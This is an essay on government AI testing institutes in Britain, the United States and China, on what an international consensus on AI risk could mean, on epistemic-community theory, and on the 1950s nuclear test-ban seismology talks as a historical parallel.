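# Government technical institutes and international agreement on AI risk

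## What the institutes are and what they could agree on

Many governments have technical bodies that test, measure, write standards and advise ministers, usually without the power to regulate. Since late 2023, several governments have set up or adapted such bodies to study advanced artificial intelligence, especially the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek build. The newer bodies are generally called AI safety institutes, or AISIs, though some have since dropped the word "safety". Much of their work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

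These institutes could play a part in diplomacy as well as domestic policy. The United States and China build most of the strongest models, and each distrusts the other's motives for talking about risk. Scientists who test the same systems might give both governments a common account of the danger, or they might equally give each government better arguments against the other.

### The British, American and Chinese bodies

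The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its website lists its tasks as studying what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, developing and testing ways to reduce the risks, and working with companies and other governments on policy. It is best known for testing models before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that this testing has exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Companies do so voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that arrangement is under threat.

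The American counterpart sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency founded in 1901 and now part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created a US AI Safety Institute there after a 2023 executive order, to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is AI companies' main point of contact in the federal government for testing. Its agreements with the companies are voluntary, but NIST (2026) reported that developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model is capable of.

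CAISI is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also had no statute of its own when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general), though CAISI remains the more familiar name.

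China's nearest single equivalent is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute and think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It was founded in 1957 and has spent most of its history working on telecommunications. It evaluates AI models on a platform called Fangsheng and writes about how to govern them, but it does not decide which models are released to the public. It also helps lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese firms. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked Chinese bodies, this role probably gives CAICT a good deal of influence over those firms. CAICT belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China presents abroad as its AISI.

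### Why none of them can block a model

In all three countries, any power to stop a model belongs to someone other than the people who test it. CAISI "is not a licensing body", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 map of US and Chinese AI agencies. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 that year, it used the Commerce Department's export controls. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which also polices online content, runs the filing and registration system through which generative AI services get clearance. British ministers proposed in October 2026 to look at new protections through a cyber security bill then before Parliament. Under the plans in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), UK AISI would evaluate models and help work out how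 to respond to incidents.

The American separation is deliberate. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of new models. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, rather than CAISI, decides whether a model is powerful enough to be covered.

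Keeping testers separate from regulators has a practical advantage, since an engineer may be franker with a tester who cannot fine the company or delay its product. But because the companies own the models, they can also refuse the tester access. The separation also limits what the institutes could achieve internationally. Even if the British, American and Chinese evaluators agreed on everything, none of them could require a company to act on it. Asia Society's analysts call this the "expertise-authority gap" and find it in both Washington and Beijing.

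### Four things that "consensus" can mean

People who hope for an international consensus on AI risk often don't say what the parties would agree on. It could be terms, methods of measurement, findings or policy, and the parties could easily agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. For example, they might agree on how to measure whether a model helps an attacker break into computer networks, say by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, but disagree on policy.

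Two governments share a vocabulary for a danger when both list it and describe it in roughly the same terms. Much of that vocabulary already exists for hacking. CAISI must evaluate cybersecurity risks, UK AISI tests for them, and CAICT's researchers have written about AI-assisted cyberattacks. But a shared phrase like "malicious actors" doesn't specify who the attacker is. An American official may picture Chinese state hackers and a Chinese official may picture American ones, so both can sign a statement that uses the phrase without changing their positions.

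Agreement on measurement is harder. If laboratories in London and Beijing each test a model on a practice network and count how many steps of an attack it completes, their scores are comparable only if they use a similar network, the same tools and number of attempts, and the same safeguard settings. A model that refuses to write attack code may score close to zero with its safeguards on and very well with them off. The American government has moved towards secrecy about its tests. Trump's order calls for a classified benchmark. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A published threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do, but without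 publication a Chinese scientist cannot repeat the test. CAISI's remit is for unclassified evaluations, so there is still some room for common methods.

Shared findings would be agreement about results. For instance, UK AISI measured the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found them about as capable as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, which users can access only through the developer. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials in Washington and Beijing could both accept those figures, yet those in Washington might see a rival catching up while those in Beijing might see a national success. Others in either capital might notice that a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model today could be free to download within half a year or so.

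That last reading concerns policy, which is what most people who want consensus hope to agree on. For hacking, both governments might promise to test every strong model before release, or to prevent publication of the parameters of any model above a certain score. They could agree on the methods and the findings without having to make such a promise.

Governments also do not have to reach these kinds of agreement in order. Two states can adopt the same rule for different reasons, one because it fears criminals and the other because it fears spies. States that work closely on testing can still differ on what to do. In October 2026, British scientists were evaluating the newest models after work with the US government, while ministers in London talked of legislating where necessary and the White House excluded licensing from its scheme.

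### The Bletchley Declaration

The widest agreement on wording so far came at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China sent a group of academics under a vice minister of science and technology, and some people had fiercely opposed inviting China at all.

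The signatories included both the United States and China, yet they agreed on a fairly specific account of the danger. They named deliberate misuse of the most capable models and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system may not do what people want. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, mentioned disinformation, and accepted that serious and even catastrophic harm was possible.

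Their promises were much looser. They resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act" on them through existing international forums, to build a shared scientific understanding, and to support an international network of research. They agreed to develop "respective" national policies, which might differ with circumstances and legal systems. They set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, and they did not commit to testing models or showing them to one another. They created no inspectors or penalties, and they set no dates apart from an intention to meet again in 2024.

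At Bletchley the governments agreed on a vocabulary, put measurement and findings on the agenda, and left policy to each government. Later descriptions tend to claim more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Xu (2026) wrote that the signatories had "committed" themselves to cooperate on research, risk assessment and mitigation. Xu also quoted Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the international scientific report that grew out of the summit, who recalled that there was "not a lot of consensus" on the technical facts when the work began. A government can sincerely sign a statement that a danger is possible while its experts still disagree about how large it is.

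Practical work on testing involved fewer countries from the start. On the summit's second day, a group of governments and companies discussed how to test new models together. The participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) include the United States, Japan, Singapore and several European countries, but not China. The network of institutes that governments formed a year later did not include China either.

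### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Within two years of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. On 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. But in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

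The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. The announcement partly supports this reading, since it stressed work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. But a letter that Kyle (2025) sent to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later suggests that the government was narrowing the institute's work more than reversing it. Kyle explained that other parts of the department would handle bias, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's remit therefore still included loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country.

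The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and announced the new centre, CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its duties. They include evaluations of "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The competitive duties are new. CAISI is to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries and look for hidden backdoors in them, to resist what the department considers needless foreign regulation of American technology, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that July, read the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation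 and speed. The duties support this reading better than the name does. NIST's page for the latest version of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats them almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

All this may not make agreement with China harder. Britain and the United States dropped bias and speech, on which they would never have agreed with China, and kept hacking and weapons, on which they might. But Chinese scientists have reason to be wary of results from a centre whose written duties include helping its own country win in AI.

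### One Chinese word for safety and security

The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" can disappear in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both. The word appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", and Chinese speakers also use it for what the AI safety institutes study. In English, safety is usually about a system causing harm by accident or through its own behaviour, while security is about protecting people and states against an enemy. A translator into English therefore has to choose between two meanings that the Chinese text may leave open.

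CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present AI safety community had formed, and DigiChina's analysts point out that its ideas differ from what "AI safety" now means internationally. The balance between *anquan* and development is also one of Xi Jinping's central political themes. The tests reflect this difference in meaning. Fangsheng checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", whereas UK AISI has said that bias and freedom of speech are outside its remit. A Chinese official could therefore report that a model had passed its *anquan* evaluation, and a British official that it had passed its safety evaluation, even though the two tests shared almost no questions.

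Diplomats may find the two meanings of *anquan* useful, since an ambiguous statement is easier to sign. But after signing a joint statement that calls for cooperation on AI *anquan*, one side could believe it had agreed to study loss of control and the other that it had agreed to respect state control of information, and neither would be violating the agreement. Shared tests would quickly reveal such a misunderstanding, because the evaluators would have to write down what counts as a failure.

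### Whether the institutes change minds

The most important open question for international agreement is whether the institutes change how rival governments see AI risk or report what their own governments already want said.

Recent events in London fit either answer. On 30 November 2026 UK AISI's two directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's position that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Also on 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026) and called for a G20 agreement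 in 2027. The timing alone doesn't show whether the scientists persuaded him or he wanted a scientific warning to accompany a policy he had already chosen.

In Washington, the centre has become less separate from the officials it advises. The administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross at the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury unwelcome findings. Others thought that being closer to the president would give the evaluators more influence. Both could be right, and the same move may well make an institute more influential at home but less credible in Beijing.

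## How experts are thought to change what states want

Scholars of international relations have long asked whether expert advisers change what a government wants or only supply reasons for what it already wanted. Many of their theories take it as given that governments want power, security and wealth, and explain when pursuing these leads them to cooperate. The theory of epistemic communities starts earlier, with how officials come to believe that a policy is in their country's interest.

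The standard version comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* opened a special issue of the journal International Organization. He defines an epistemic community ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

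- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed standards for deciding what counts as knowledge in their field;
- a policy aim, to which they apply their professional skills in the belief that people will be better off for it.

A group of AI researchers would qualify if, for example, they all wanted people to keep control of AI systems, believed that certain training methods make a model more likely to deceive its users, accepted the same kinds of experiment as evidence for that belief, and pressed governments to require such experiments before release. Haas stresses that the group defines its own tests of validity. Ministers may know that these tests exist but be unable to apply them, so they have to take the experts' word that a claim has passed.

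### From uncertainty to institutions

According to Haas, experts can influence policy when officials are uncertain about the effects of their choices. A government's success may depend heavily on what other governments do, or an action may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Officials in that position can often list what might happen but can't assign probabilities, and may not even know which policy would serve their own political interests. They often admit this and ask for help only after a crisis, because in ordinary times they follow established routines. Sometimes experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a result that gets into the news.

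The officials then need someone to interpret the problem by explaining how some physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough. Experts can explain causes, trace how one problem affects another, work out who would gain and lose, and draft policies. This may lead officials to revise their idea of the national interest. For instance, a government that regards a pollutant as its neighbour's problem may reconsider when it learns that the wind blows the pollutant back. Experts also influence decisions by ruling out some of the options from which politicians choose.

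Officials who accept the experts' view may appoint them to ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. The experts' assumptions then become part of how those organisations work, and cooperation can continue after the balance of power that first supported it has changed. These officials can also press the view on other governments, so an idea held by experts in one country may shape policy in several.

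In *The emergence of cooperation*, an article about American arms-control experts in the same special issue, Adler (1992) compares this process to evolution. Experts come up with new ideas, politicians select some, and those persist and spread at home and abroad. Haas adds that ideas need people to spread them through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts. Because politicians choose which ideas to adopt, a well-supported idea can lose to a weaker one that suits more of the people in power.

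Even when experts persuade governments, the governments may not cooperate. Haas cites negotiations over international commodity arrangements, where the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed after new research produced a consensus that cooperating would bring no joint gains. Similarly, if American and Chinese experts came to agree that the first country to build a much stronger AI system would gain a lasting advantage over the other, their agreement might well speed up the race to build one.

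### Interest groups, professions and bureaucracies

Ministers take advice from many kinds of people, and most of them don't form an epistemic community. Haas separates the main groups by what their members have in common:

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Body of knowledge | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
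| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Legislature or government agency | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

In disputes over whaling, for example, whale biologists advised governments alongside whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. The managers had a commercial interest and the campaigners had a cause, and either could keep arguing for the same policy whatever the biologists discovered. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs. This is a demanding standard, and an observer can't tell whether experts meet it until such evidence appears.

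A profession is usually too broad to qualify. Economists, for example, share methods but disagree about what governments should do. A narrower school such as the Keynesians comes closer because its members agreed on both an analysis and a set of policies. Bureaucracies are different because, according to Haas, their officials work largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

### How united the experts need to be

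Mai'a Davis Cross argued in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that researchers had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to single groups of scientists. She also argued that epistemic communities vary in strength, rather than simply existing or not, and that more cohesive ones are more likely to persuade. She would measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture.

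Cross's best evidence comes from the European Union. Senior military officers from the member states, who have similar training and careers, sit on a committee that advises on defence. She reports that when a government gives its officer a firm position that contradicts the group's consensus, the officer will often stay away and send a deputy to read out the instructions. The EU's ambassadors also tend to urge their own governments to support common action when they could be bargaining for national advantage.

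These officials, however, represent allied governments that have already agreed to work through common institutions. American and Chinese AI evaluators don't even belong to the same network of institutes. It's also unclear how united experts must be to change what states want. The American arms-control community that Adler studied was made up of several factions with some common ground against their rivals.

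Cross plays down the role of crises as well. She regards uncertainty as normal in international politics, and argues that experts may have to establish themselves before a crisis to be heard during it. A change in what experts agree on can be enough to make new policy possible. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Once they settled the question in the late 1890s, governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

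### Experts on the government payroll

The AI institutes pose a problem for the theory because most of their experts are civil servants or work for bodies under a ministry. A minister can set an institute's remit, cut its budget or stop it publishing. Haas warns that scientists inside a bureaucracy aren't immune to bureaucratic pressure or political temptation. But he also lists government research bodies among the places where an epistemic community could gain influence over policy.

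Cross is more optimistic. She points out that governments have sometimes created such communities, as the US government did when it first selected the arms-control experts whom Adler studied, and that experts inside government have easier access to decision-makers. To distinguish members of these communities from ordinary officials, she suggests asking whether they produce more than their formal duties require, knew one another or trained together beforehand, meet outside work, and hold professional norms that don't come from the job. Answering these questions would require many interviews.

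By these criteria, an AI institute as a whole probably isn't an epistemic community. Such a community's policy aims have to come from its members' expertise, since, as Cross notes, experts who appear to have another motive lose authority with the people they advise. CAISI has a duty to promote American dominance, which its evaluators could not derive from test results. But an individual evaluator in London may share values, methods and policy aims with researchers at universities and AI companies, and so belong to a community that extends well beyond the institute. The institute would then give that community a foothold in government, which it could easily lose if ministers can reorganise the institute at will.

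Evaluators in different countries may instead form what Adler and another political scientist, Vincent Pouliot, call a community of practice, whose members do the same kind of skilled work. Cross objects to treating epistemic communities as one type of community of practice, because people can share a practice without sharing a policy goal. But the lack of a shared policy goal may be an advantage for the institutes, since ministers would have less reason to stop evaluators who agreed only on how to run a test.

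### Bargaining, framing and politics

James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, objected in the same issue of International Organization. He thought an epistemic community was better understood as a coalition whose members have to win allies and overcome opponents, much like anyone else who wants a policy adopted. According to Cross, Sebenius and a later critic, Claire Dunlop, both argue that experts inevitably become political activists and end up relying on bargaining instead of the authority of their knowledge.

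Haas can accept much of Sebenius's account, since he counts coalition building as part of what experts do. But coalition building doesn't explain where the experts' goal comes from. If it comes from a belief about causes, the coalition should weaken when that belief turns out to be wrong, whereas a coalition based on money or office has no such reason to break up. Sebenius therefore better describes how experts win, while Haas explains more about why they wanted the policy.

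Karen Litfin made a different criticism in a 1994 book on the ozone negotiations. She argued that scientific knowledge reaches politicians through brokers, who select and frame it, and that the framing can matter more than the findings. Brokers could do the same with the British measurements of Chinese models, which Washington and Beijing could read so differently. Haas also describes the information that experts provide as a product of interpretation, but he focuses mostly on the people who produce the knowledge. If Litfin is right, the people who write the summaries and brief the ministers deserve at least as much attention.

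Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, argues that societies make science and politics together, an idea she calls co-production. Political institutions influence which questions scientists ask and what evidence people find credible, and scientific knowledge in turn affects how those institutions work. She therefore objects to treating science and politics as separate things, one of which acts on the other. If she is right, researchers who ask whether the science came before the policy may find that neither came first.

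Rival accounts of AI risk illustrate her point. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines three manifestos that picture the future differently. Writers who fear human extinction call for technical research and global containment. "Accelerationists" see regulation as a threat to innovation and to their country's advantage over its rivals. A third group of critics puts present harms such as surveillance and racial bias first. The comparison shows how much of a policy a description of the danger may already contain, but it covers only one manifesto from each camp, so it can't show how common the views are.

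Haas agrees that society conditions what experts believe, but argues that it affects them differently and that they can sometimes correct for it. One of his examples is C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Haas's argument implies that if American and Chinese AI evaluators, who work under very different political systems, independently reached the same result, neither country's politics would explain it well. Adler has since moved some way towards the critics. In an interview for Faculti's *Epistemic communities of practice* (2023), he called the original research incomplete because it neglected the relationship between knowledge, power and practice.

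### The realist objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and national interest, offer a simpler explanation, that governments listen to the experts who suit them. Haas admits that leaders sometimes want advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to blame if it fails. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) is hopeful about exchanges between scientists, partly because scientists find it easier than politicians to admit uncertainty, but it too warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe "independent" expertise for their own purposes.

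The political scientist Ronald Krebs, whose criticisms Cross summarises, adds that experts may reflect the culture and strategic interests of their own countries. He accepts that experts might dominate decisions about pollution or the details of using military force, but doubts that leaders turn to them on the basic issues of international relations.

Haas replies that leaders can't always pick a convenient expert, because under real uncertainty they don't know which advice will prove convenient. Experts brought in for political reasons may also steer policy in a direction the leader never intended. This is plausible, but evidence that Haas himself reviews gives reason for caution. Earlier studies had found that scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policy. Governments had guarded their independence as closely in technical matters as in security, and contacts between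 officials of different countries tended to fade once an issue became politically important. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry found that the economists who planned the post-war economy could agree only on subjects at some distance from politics.

AI is close to states' security interests, since the institutes test for abilities that armies and intelligence services want. Other explanations of the experts' influence therefore have to improve on the realist one, which is that governments follow advice that already suits them. But the realist explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because whenever a government follows an expert, a realist can say the advice must have suited it. To test the claim fairly, a realist would have to identify the government's interests, and the policy they favored, before looking at what the experts advised.

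### AI safety researchers as an epistemic community

Several writers have applied the idea to people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. The fullest study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), describes a community that grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, a movement to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. It covers four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. People who joined through a student group might read the same books, take jobs at AI companies or policy organisations, and keep discussing their work on the same forums. Such a group is cohesive by Cross's measures of training, contact and common culture.

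Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, as one with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They focus on how the AI safety community sustains itself, so their work is better evidence that the community exists than that it has changed what any state wants. They do report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to it for solutions. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw strength in the community's mix of countries and disciplines, but wrote that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made headlines without slowing that development.

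Outsiders may trust the community less because it is so close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual community outside academia, these researchers may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its faults. An official in Beijing, or a sceptical one in Washington, has little reason to trust standards of evidence that a small group of like-minded people set for themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and document their tests so that others could challenge the findings.

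Only some of this work deals with China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by prominent technical and policy figures in both countries. Some people on each side worried about systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. These experts seem to share some beliefs about what could go wrong, but we can't tell from their public statements how widely their colleagues agree, or whether the two sides would accept the same experiment as proof.

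Kalish addresses the question most directly in *Existential Risk*, a thesis covering both countries from 2015 to 2024. He concludes that AI safety researchers had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence over policy because great-power competition constrained them. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political divisions and pressure for deregulation followed. This is compatible with the findings of Ahmed and her colleagues, since a group can change how people talk about a danger without changing what governments do about it.

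### Five questions for the cases

Haas recommends showing that experts influenced a decision by identifying the community's members and their beliefs, tracing what they did, and working out which other outcomes they prevented. He also suggests comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they weren't, and looking at policy before, during and after their involvement. Five questions follow from this method and from the objections to the theory.

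1. Do experts on both sides share causal beliefs and tests of validity? A joint statement like the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence of this. Haas suggests checking whether experts use the same variables and equations in their models. For AI, the nearest equivalent is whether they run comparable tests.

2. Did their agreement come before the political decision? If it came afterwards, it can't have caused the decision. Even the right order proves little by itself, since both may have had a common cause, such as an alarming incident.

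3. Did the experts reach decision-makers? Their names may appear on delegation lists, background papers or records of briefings. It is stronger evidence if an official's position changed after the contact, or if the experts' wording turns up in a policy that previously lacked it.

4. Would interests alone explain the outcome? One has to set out what the government stood to gain or lose, commercially and militarily, and what it would probably have done without the advice. Experts deserve more credit when a government accepts a cost that it had earlier refused, or when another government with similar interests and no such advisers acts differently.

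5. Did the outcome survive a change of government? If a policy disappears with the minister who adopted it, the experts may have had good access to one person and little else. In China, where one party stays in power, the nearest equivalent is whether a policy outlasts the officials who sponsored it or a shift in the leadership's priorities.

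## Nuclear test-ban talks and the seismologists

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested most of their bombs in the open air. Fallout from one American test in 1954 killed a Japanese fisherman, and many physicians and biologists warned that radioactive material was spreading around the world. Both superpowers became interested in a ban on testing. The United States would not sign one without a way to detect violations, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first and suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. The two governments therefore sent scientists to work out whether a country could test a bomb in secret. The scientists initially agreed on an answer, but then disagreed about it and slowly reached agreement again over the next four decades.

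### The Geneva system of 1958

The Soviet and American leaders had different ideas of what a technical agreement would commit them to. Nikita Khrushchev at first refused to send experts because he regarded a test ban as a political matter. President Eisenhower replied that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, whereas the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

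The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. One Western team, from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Of the three American delegates, one opposed a test ban, one was a moderate supporter, and the chairman, the physicist James Fisk, was neutral. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, while the US State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

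The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Explosions deep underground were harder, because only their seismic waves escape and earthquakes produce similar waves. There was also almost no data, since only one contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place, an American test called Rainier in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

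The experts settled on one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. The experts wanted at least five stations to get a clear record of this first movement.

The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 and thought that existing earthquake observatories could monitor underground tests. Western delegates objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

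William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then proposed a compromise designed for explosions of five kilotons, with 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. It would identify about 90 per cent of events of that size or larger. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan.

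*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, describes how the Soviets gave way on several points. When they presented theoretical figures for the distance at which a listening post could hear an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 records of real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes. They also agreed to 15 to 20 control posts on their own soil, and to occasional sampling flights over it in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board.

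Western delegates changed their minds too. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a network they could evade, and Scoville reports that everyone he discussed it with had abandoned that suspicion by the end. But the evidence alone may not have persuaded the Soviets. Scoville attributed their concessions to a desire for agreement, and their delegation seems to have waited weeks for instructions from Moscow before it accepted the flights.

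The experts left open the important question of when to hold an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event that the network could not identify, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### How the agreement came apart

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958, as the United States was finishing a new series of tests, Hardtack II. American seismologists used records from two of its underground explosions, Blanca and Logan, to check and revise the Geneva estimates. They found the first movement of the ground harder to pick out from background noise than they had assumed. They also decided that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's waves, because the seven best stations near it had given unusually high readings.

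An explosion that produces weaker waves resembles a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the network would have many more false alarms to rule out. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network would reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons, and that it would need far more stations to bring that threshold back to five kilotons.

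A few weeks later Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, presented a theory of how to hide a test. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity does not permanently deform the surrounding rock, so the rock passes on a much weaker wave. Seismologists call this decoupling. Latter calculated that it could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb. A panel of American experts chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of about ten more likely.

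According to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), the panel's job was also to improve the network without adding manned control posts. It recommended increasing the number of seismometers at each post from ten to 100 and adding unmanned stations in earthquake zones. But for months the Soviets refused to consider the new data, and they asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

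In November 1959 the Soviets finally sent their seismologists to a second technical meeting in Geneva. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) uses the verbatim records to show how the two delegations drew opposite conclusions from the same explosions. The Soviets wanted to leave out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, in a "shadow zone" where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans kept every reading. As a result, the Soviets calculated a magnitude of 5.1 for the underground test Blanca, while the Americans calculated 4.8.

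Each delegation then fitted a formula for how the magnitude M depends on the yield Y in kilotons:

- American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons the formulas give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The difference matters because many earthquakes fall between those two magnitudes. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets eventually put it at 3,000.

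The argument over decoupling was less evenly balanced. Soviet scientists first claimed that a cavity would make no difference to the signal, or might even strengthen it. Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a test ban, defended the theory alongside Latter, who opposed one, so the Americans were not just arguing for their preferred policies. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets later accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. At the end of the meeting, the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached a separate statement of their views.

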